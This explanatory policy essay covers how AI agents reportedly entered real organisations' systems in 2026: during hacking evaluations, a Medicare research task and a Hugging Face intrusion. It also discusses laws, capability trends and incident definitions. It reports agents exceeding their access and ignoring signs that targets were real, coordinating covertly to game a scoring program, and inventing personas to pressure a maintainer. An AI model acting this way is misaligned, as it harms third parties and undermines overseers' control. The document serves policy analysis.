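# International agreements on AI cyber capabilities and AI agents that escape containment

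## What happened when AI agents entered outside systems in 2026

International agreements on AI incidents would have governments warn one another, share technical information and help with repairs when an AI system enters computers without permission. They could also limit how companies test and release their most capable systems. Such agreements became a practical concern in 2026, when AI systems from four American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) entered outside organisations' computer systems, including an Australian government health statistics portal. In the cases the companies have described, nobody ordered an attack on the real victim.

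### Agents, sandboxes and capability tests

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Before releasing one, a developer runs capability evaluations, which measure how far the model gets on hard tasks, to learn what it could do if misused. Hacking ability is usually tested with a capture-the-flag exercise. The tester hides secret information, the "flag", on a machine in a simulated network, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it.

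Developers normally run these exercises in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model under test or in training away from outside systems. The sandbox is the main protection because testers remove others on purpose. In its technical report on the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI explained that it turns off certain safeguards during such tests so that the results reflect the model's actual abilities. A hacking evaluation may therefore combine a new and unusually capable model, few filters, and an instruction to attack something.

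An agent escapes from containment when it acts on systems outside the environment its developer meant to confine it to. It can do this without breaking through any barrier, and in several of the 2026 cases somebody had left a way out open by mistake. Escape is a much broader term than loss of control, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 reserves for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. In the best documented cases of 2026, the operators shut the agents down once they noticed the escape.

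### The tests built by Irregular, January to May

The earliest known case happened in January 2026 but became public only in August. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a capture-the-flag exercise built by Irregular, a security testing firm with offices in Israel and the United States, according to Semafor. The model was told, incorrectly, that it had no internet access. In a later alignment assessment (a study of whether its models had behaved as intended), Anthropic said that the model broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The harm is less well documented. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), a second-hand summary of press coverage, reports that the model gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information.

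From April onward, three other Claude models got into the systems of three more organisations, again during Irregular's exercises and after being told they were offline. The primary account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which leaves out the victims' names and countries. Claude Opus 4.7 did the worst damage. The invented company in its exercise happened to share a name with a real one, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into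 the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped after concluding the target was real.

Anthropic found these three cases because OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its test runs, and by 24 July it had identified all three. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three victims. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Irregular then alerted its other customers. OpenAI (2026) dates its notice to 29 July, and Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* dates Google's to the end of the month. It is doubtful that anyone would have found these break-ins so soon, or perhaps at all, if Hugging Face had not caught the one by OpenAI's agents.

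OpenAI's case resembled that of Claude Opus 4.7. An OpenAI model mistook a real website for the fictional target, exploited it, and found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular identified no effect beyond the site's own data. OpenAI published this on 4 August. Meta's disclosure, also in August, contains the least detail. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Meta said its model had neither escaped a secure testing space nor carried out an advanced attack.

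Google waited the longest to disclose what had happened. On 18 September, it confirmed that Gemini had entered the protected systems of three real companies in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real, that no damage followed, and that the companies had since been informed. It also said it had seen no need to tell the public because the model's safety mechanisms had worked. That reasoning is debatable, since Gemini was already inside the systems when it stopped.

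Observers disagree about how much these cases reveal about AI rather than careless test design. Irregular has said that all the disclosures concern the same underlying issue, and Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a single badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem. This view has considerable merit. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traced the problem to one evaluation scenario and said such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. But Anthropic's July report describes three different scenarios, which does not quite match Irregular's account of one.

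An open internet connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they kept going. In July Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew much of that assessment after a fuller analysis found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Its researchers re-ran the Mythos 5 case from various points with the evidence edited. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models said they were in a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to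 real systems. The research model's decision to stop is also limited reassurance, because it continued its attack in most of the repetitions when Anthropic repeated that run.

### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents were meanwhile reaching outside systems from OpenAI's own infrastructure, some of them during training rather than testing. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's access token, left exposed on the internet, to look for a file it needed. On 26 May, other agents used six such tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked RubyGems, a community-run service for distributing software, in May.

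On 18 June (early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia), an agent assigned to research public spending on medicine broke into an Australian government system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

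OpenAI said the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names and wrote one small test file to the server. The company found no sign that the agent had opened patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The case is in one respect more troubling than those at Irregular, where models told to hack something attacked the wrong target, because this agent was asked to look up figures and broke in after it was denied access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI said this happened during an evaluation.

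OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a routine check. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The public learned of it on 24 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that day that he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay and that investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

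Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and that its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical counterparts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

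### Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

The largest break-in was at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that it never intended to release. Starting on 8 July, agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their exercises and broke in to get them.

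Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the company's production server workers and obtained administrator-level access to parts of its computing infrastructure. They took production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied data from private datasets. During the intrusion, they used accounts and software belonging to customers of two other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

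Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company described an attack by an autonomous AI agent, did not know who was responsible, and had already reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer. On 19 July, an unrelated alert led OpenAI's staff to look at the evaluation. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials in files saved from an account that the agents had used for storage on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its agents' likely role the same day and told the public on 21 July.

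Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported several earlier warning signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline. It resumed its cyber evaluations two days later, and agents were on the internet again within another day.

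OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work on the company's premises on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings separately under the same title. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, had used an unsanctioned message board. They had found a general way to cheat on the exercise within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. This attempt to get a better score led to a large, coordinated intrusion into an outside company's live systems. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents taking part in the attack.

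### The British government's test runs, 25 to 28 July

Less than two weeks later, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, had its own case while running a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. It had deliberately left the internet connected so that agents could download tools, and had asked for the developers' cyber filters to be off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

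In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because people were vigilant. Its monitoring issued an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped everything within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, and its account was public by the next day.

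AISI has insisted that no model escaped its sandbox. This is correct, but the testers had given the agents a connection, and the agents used it for purposes the testers had never authorised. Irregular had no part in these runs, which weakens the suggestion that one supplier's mistake accounts for the year's events. A state body ran the agents and held the evidence, which also complicates the usual picture of a private company causing an incident and a government hearing about it.

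### What remained undisclosed, and the dates

Some of the agents' conduct fell short of a break-in. In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted a day later that it had not made the episode public. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company had kept quiet for weeks. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI explained that Hugging Face had been a security incident, whereas the wiki was an example of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. Investigators later found more than ten other websites that agents had used for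 messages. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* notes that this did not amount to hacking.

The most recent case with any public detail concerns the Australian state of New South Wales. Kwon told the Sydney hearing that, in the week before he spoke, real-time monitoring had allowed OpenAI to alert the state's government to another hack within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* gives no further details. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, and its review of past activity goes back to November 2025. Most of those organisations remain unnamed, so the table includes only the cases that someone has described. For the Irregular tests of OpenAI's and Meta's models, the table uses the month Constantin gives.

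| When | Developer and setting | System entered and country | Harm | Developer knew | Victim told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic; Irregular's test | Third parties; country undisclosed | Administrator access, altered settings, personal information read (OffSeq) | August | By September | By 10 September |
| From April | Anthropic; Irregular's tests | Three organisations; countries undisclosed | Stolen credentials, live data taken, records deleted, malicious code on 15 systems | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July |
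| May | Google; Irregular's test | Three companies; countries undisclosed | Unauthorised access; no damage, according to Google | End of July | Date undisclosed | 18 September |
| May | OpenAI; Irregular's test | One website; country undisclosed | Access to the site and its data | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| May | Meta; Irregular's test | An outside service; country undisclosed | No public detail | Late July | Date undisclosed | August |
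| 18 June | OpenAI; research task during an evaluation | Medicare statistics portal, Australia | Non-public files read; no patient records found affected | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI; internal hacking test | Hugging Face, United States | Administrator-level access, credentials and private code taken | 20 July | 20 July (had already detected it) | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
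| 25–28 July | AISI testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | GitHub, its users and other online services; victims' countries undisclosed | Attempted attacks; no lasting harm found | AISI 28 July; OpenAI 3 August | GitHub before publication | By 4 August |
| Around the start of October | OpenAI; setting undisclosed | New South Wales government, Australia | No public detail | Date undisclosed | Within 48 hours | 6 October |

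### People who attack with AI

A different problem arises when people or governments deliberately use an AI system to attack others. The best-known example predates all of these cases. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers who, according to the company, were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign that September. The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI model Claude once again* reports roughly 30 attacks on corporations and governments, with AI automating up to 80% to 90% of the work. Google has since identified an attack in which, Semafor reported, the attackers used AI to find a previously unknown software flaw.

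An agreement might have to treat agents that exceed their authority differently from espionage campaigns. When an agent exceeds its authority, the developer holds the records, can stop the run and has no stake in the intrusion succeeding. Its government risks little more than some embarrassment by passing on a warning. In an espionage campaign, the people who know most about the intrusion have the most reason to hide it from the victim, so a promise to notify would do very little good. If anything restrains them, it might be a rule about how states may behave, with some prospect of a penalty for breaking it.

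A victim cannot easily tell whether an intrusion was ordered or accidental. Hugging Face could see that an autonomous agent was in its systems but not whether anyone had sent it, and it went to the police. Its announcement and OpenAI's were five days apart. If the victim had been a ministry and the traffic had come from a rival power, officials would have had to decide how to interpret the intrusion during that time. A government that had ordered an intrusion could also claim it was a testing accident. The developer's records would be the natural way to check, but investigators would have to read them with care, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR's investigators examined were spoofed. An incident channel between governments would therefore have to carry warnings and questions before the cause was known.

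## What one government can and cannot do alone

One government could deal with much of what went wrong in 2026. Every developer in the publicly described cases is American, so American lawmakers could make all of them report break-ins, admit inspectors to their test environments and pay fines for carelessness. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a similar concentration across the industry, with a few firms in the United States and China making the most capable models and the two countries controlling about 90% of the computing power for developing and running them.

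The American government has shown that it can, acting alone, get frontier AI models taken off the market worldwide at short notice. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. No international body has comparable power over AI developers.

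National action also suits failures of containment. Woodward and Rogoyski trace the Hugging Face break-in to human failures, since OpenAI disabled safeguards in an environment it had not properly isolated. They conclude that a substantial share of the near-term risk is a containment problem, and that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure. If so, a domestic rule on how companies build and monitor their sandboxes might prevent more break-ins than a diplomatic agreement on what to do after one. This seems right for the tests at Irregular, where the internet connection was a mistake, but less convincing for AISI's own tests, where the connection was deliberate.

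### Powers and start dates

The main measures that could apply when an AI agent enters an outside system are these:

| Measure | Start | Main powers or duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order a withdrawal from the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
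| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditors at six companies; voluntary |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers report safety incidents within 72 hours; fines |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Audits of frontier developers |
| United Kingdom, amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Tabled 19 October 2026; detailed rules to follow | The government can gather information about incidents involving AI agents |
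| Australia, planned AI law | Bill due in parliament in 2027 | Mandatory incident reports, a safety regulator and large fines |

The Commission has the widest powers in the table, but the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that a company carries out before putting a model on the market. The Act may therefore not cover Anthropic's internal research model or the persistent model that OpenAI never intended to release, or the companies could at least argue that it doesn't.

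Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets a tighter deadline. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to send an early warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product or that a severe incident has affected its security, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The duty concerns the manufacturer's own product, so a developer whose agent breaks into somebody else's system would probably have nothing to report. Since 30 September, Italy has also had criminal penalties for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight in high-risk AI systems.

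The binding U.S. rules in the table all come from the states. The California and New York deadlines are short, but both laws are mainly about catastrophic harm, and an intrusion like the one at Medicare probably would not count. Illinois' audits will take effect last, but they could matter more because an auditor may find a break-in that the company has missed.

Australia has moved fastest since October, at least in its announcements. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the Medicare breach. One is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as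 settled, which goes further than the recommendation. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. It has not published the review's findings.

HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, an aggregator's version of the news, adds that the reporting deadline is still open and that companies which report in time can expect some protection from penalties. That protection is sensible because most of what anyone knows about the 2026 break-ins came from the companies responsible, and a law that simply punished them for each one would give them a reason to look less carefully. The companies may not resist a reporting duty. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome one,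 and conceded that disclosure is currently voluntary.

Britain's plans are less definite. On 12 October the government said it would look at how companies could report near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. It also began planning for major incidents involving AI agents. These could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally prepare for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government tabled its amendment a week later.

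Commentators disagree about what the amendment does. Miller's *Cyber security* describes a modest power to gather information after an agent has caused an incident, with near misses reported "voluntarily, if at all". Miller also notes that when an MP asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much broader power, under which an AI developer anywhere in the world could become a "critical supplier" if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Ministers could then, on her reading, inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions. Both are opinion pieces, and the amendment's scope will depend largely on secondary legislation that does not yet exist.

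### Three countries and one break-in

Suppose a Californian company's agent runs on rented servers in Ireland and breaks into a business in India. California can receive a report and fine the company. Ireland can access the servers. India has the best reason to act because the victim is there, but its police have no authority in California or Ireland. None of the measures in the table guarantees that anyone will tell India. A report under SB 53 goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to pass it to a foreign victim.

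Tewari's newspaper column *Agentic AI* reports that India's Computer Emergency Response Team revealed in October 2026 that AI agents being tested had entered the systems of several Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. According to Tewari, none of the organisations had noticed, and each case came to light only because the developer reviewed its own activity and chose to disclose it. Even if India passed a strict reporting law, disclosure by a foreign company would still depend on whether the company feared Indian penalties.

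National laws may even make it difficult for some governments to warn one another. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that Britain's commitments on the bill include restricting international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. India is not among these countries, so if British officials used the bill's powers to learn that an agent had broken into an Indian hospital, they might need another legal route to tell the Indian government. There are still decent reasons to limit who receives details of unrepaired security flaws.

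A victim's government has some leverage if the developer wants to do business in its country. OpenAI sent a senior executive to Sydney to answer questions, and Australia's planned fines would presumably worry a company with Australian customers. Small countries have less leverage. Even Britain may have less than it appears to, because, as Smith points out, it has no general-purpose model developer of its own. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. The percentages do not show how many of the delays a rule caused, but her worry about leverage is reasonable. A country that shuts out a developer also denies its own security teams the developer's best tools for finding flaws.

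### Finding out

Australia learned of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI itself did not know about it for up to 55 of those days. The company had documented the breach by 12 August but took at least 29 more days to email Services Australia.

A reporting duty would have shortened only the delay after OpenAI found out. If New York's 72-hour limit had run from 12 August, Australia could have heard by 15 August, still 58 days after the breach. California's 15-day limit would have ended on 27 August. Both are best-case dates, because they assume that the breach met the legal definition of an incident and that someone in the United States would have passed the report to Australia.

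A government could shorten the 55 days only by making developers look for break-ins. Anthropic found three break-ins in only about a day once it began searching its past test runs. The country where a developer keeps its records could order such a search after any serious incident, or require one every month. A victim's government would find it much harder to order a search from abroad, especially if, like Australia's in July, it did not yet know it was a victim.

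Australia also caused some of the delay itself. According to HeadTopics, Services Australia took four days to investigate the breach and report it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. The review's recommendations include clearer rules on when government agencies must pass such reports up. Australia can adopt these rules without any other government's agreement, and without them a prompt international warning could go unread at the wrong agency.

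### How quickly AI models are getting better at hacking

Laws take months or years to start working, and the models improve in the meantime. AISI has measured this in two ways.

One is a collection of short, self-contained tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI rates each task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks and calculates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. Each attempt may use at most 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI keeps this limit low to compare models over time, and acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do.

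According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. AISI had estimated 8 months the previous November. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, far exceeded the trend. AISI cannot say precisely by how much, because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI also does not know whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

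Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar pace in a separate study. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus tested models with the help of ten professional security experts and put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. Lyptus used a 50% success rate, so its time horizons are not comparable with AISI's.

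AISI's other measurement, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network. The network has about 20 machines in four subnets, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside it. To steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, an agent has to map the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, which determine the score. Agents work with Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools, and can use up to 100 million tokens.

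Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of one simulation. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI noted that the improvement came without a new model release. Such an improvement could go untested under a law that requires testing only when a company launches a product.

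The simulated networks have no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a success shows only that a model can get through a poorly protected network once it is inside. In both measurements, testers told the models to attack something, so the results cannot show how often an agent with a different task will decide to break in somewhere. A more capable agent will probably get further if it escapes, but it is not necessarily more likely to escape.

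If a quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t/d* during a delay of *t* months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.5 in the 84 days (about 2.8 months) before Australia was told. It grows by a factor of about 14 in the roughly 18 months between the governor signing SB 315 and the start of Illinois' audits. A time horizon of 16 minutes would become 24 minutes after the first delay and nearly four hours after the second. The table repeats the calculation with the figure from Lyptus and with AISI's older estimate.

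| Delay | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 5.7 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 days | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 6 times | 4 times | 3 times |
| 18 months | 14 times | 9 times | 5 times |

These figures are calculated from a narrow set of tests and are not a forecast, and AISI warns against treating its curve as a prediction. The factor of 14 also doesn't measure how much more damage a model could do, since a task that takes an expert four hours is not necessarily 14 times as harmful as one that takes 16 minutes. The short delays look fairly harmless at any of the doubling times. The long ones are a problem even at the slowest pace in the table, because a technical threshold written into a statute will describe models several times weaker than the ones it first applies to.

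Lawmakers can reduce the risk that capability thresholds become outdated by leaving them to a regulator that can revise them. A simple duty to report unauthorised access would also be slow to become outdated, because it does not depend on how capable the model is. The speed of AI progress is therefore a stronger argument against detailed capability rules than against national laws in general.

### Models that anyone can download

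A national law works best on a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because the company can monitor users, block accounts or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, permanently gives up that control. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it without being monitored.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones. GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. In a simulation called The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. AISI is less confident in the longer figure because it comes from very few simulations, while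 the shorter one comes from many tasks. The lag was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The gap seems even smaller given the difference in price. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised rates, a 100-million-token attempt at the simulation cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

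The lag may not stay this short. AISI cautions that its result does not show whether open-weight developers will soon match the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Evidence from July suggests they had not yet done so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its American counterpart, found Kimi K3, a new Chinese model due for open release, significantly below the most recent frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. They also report that in a benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Even a one-in-ten success rate is still useful to an attacker, who can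 try more than once.

GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 all come from Chinese companies, so an American law cannot stop their release. Even a Chinese law could not recall copies already downloaded in other countries. Reporting duties are also harder to apply to models that anyone can download. In the 2026 cases, a developer had records of what its agents had done and could hand them over. When somebody downloads a model and runs an agent on it, the developer may never know, and the records stay with a person whom no government has identified. The duty would have to fall on whoever operates the agent, and these operators are much more numerous than the handful of companies that develop the models, and much harder to inspect.

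The eighteen-month legal timetable is also two and a half to four and a half times as long as AISI's estimate of the lag. If the lag holds, people will be able to download models as good at hacking as those of mid-2026 well before the first audit under SB 315.

### What an agreement would add

Treaties usually take longer than statutes, so a government worried about a doubling time of a few months has good reason to hesitate before negotiating one. Britain's approach illustrates the risk. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach may not always be enough. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his hope for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which would, among other things, have developers report incidents quickly.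 According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. If the compact takes a year, the arithmetic above implies growth by a factor of about 6, and if the talks fail, Britain will have neither the compact nor the law. The cyber bill reduces this risk somewhat, but a government that can already require companies to report incidents should not wait for the G20 to do so.

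But an agreement does not have to be a treaty. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after its developer, Moonshot, released the model. They could do this because they already worked together. It was an easy case because two allies were examining a third country's product. A government would find it much harder to warn a rival about a break-in by its own national champion, though such warnings could also begin as an arrangement between agencies.

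An agreement could remove much of the jurisdiction problem among the countries that joined. California or the US federal government would have to warn India, and Indian investigators would have a way to request the developer's records. An agreement would also partly address the knowledge problem by shortening the time between one government learning of a break-in and another being able to act. It would not uncover a break-in that the developer had missed unless members also promised to make their companies search.

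Negotiators cannot change the pace of AI progress, and they could easily make its effects worse by putting thresholds in a treaty. Changing those thresholds generally takes the consent of many governments, whereas a legislature can amend its own law. It would be safer to agree on who warns whom and how soon, and let technical bodies such as AISI revise the rest. No agreement can recall models that are already public, but one that included China might delay the release of more dangerous models. Without China, other governments could do little more than use the 4 to 7 months to repair their own systems.

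## What counts as an incident

Governments have to agree on what an AI incident is before they can promise to warn one another about them. Several definitions already exist, mostly written for companies reporting to their own regulators. They differ on basic points, most importantly whether an event must have harmed somebody to count. Requiring harm would exclude much of what AI agents did in 2026, but if every danger counted, officials could receive too many reports about events that no foreign government needs to know about.

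### Incidents and hazards

The broadest definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, which published them in 2024. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment, or it can be a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. A serious incident involves a death or a grave form of one of the other harms. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a near miss counts as a hazard.

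These definitions don't require anyone to report anything, but they do settle, at least on paper, a question that had divided earlier efforts. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that the OECD found laws and databases varied widely on whether near misses qualify and whether actual harm is necessary. The OECD chose to include both harmful events and near misses, under different names. The weak point is the word "plausibly", because almost any misstep by a capable agent could plausibly lead to harm. A duty to report every hazard would therefore depend heavily on what harms each company could imagine.

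### The European Union's definitions

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines only serious incidents. One occurs when "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" directly or indirectly leads to any of four harms:

- death or "serious harm to a person's health"
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
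- "serious harm to property or the environment"

The list is close to the OECD's. The European Commission (2025) confirms in draft guidance on reporting that it wants to follow the OECD's framework wherever possible.

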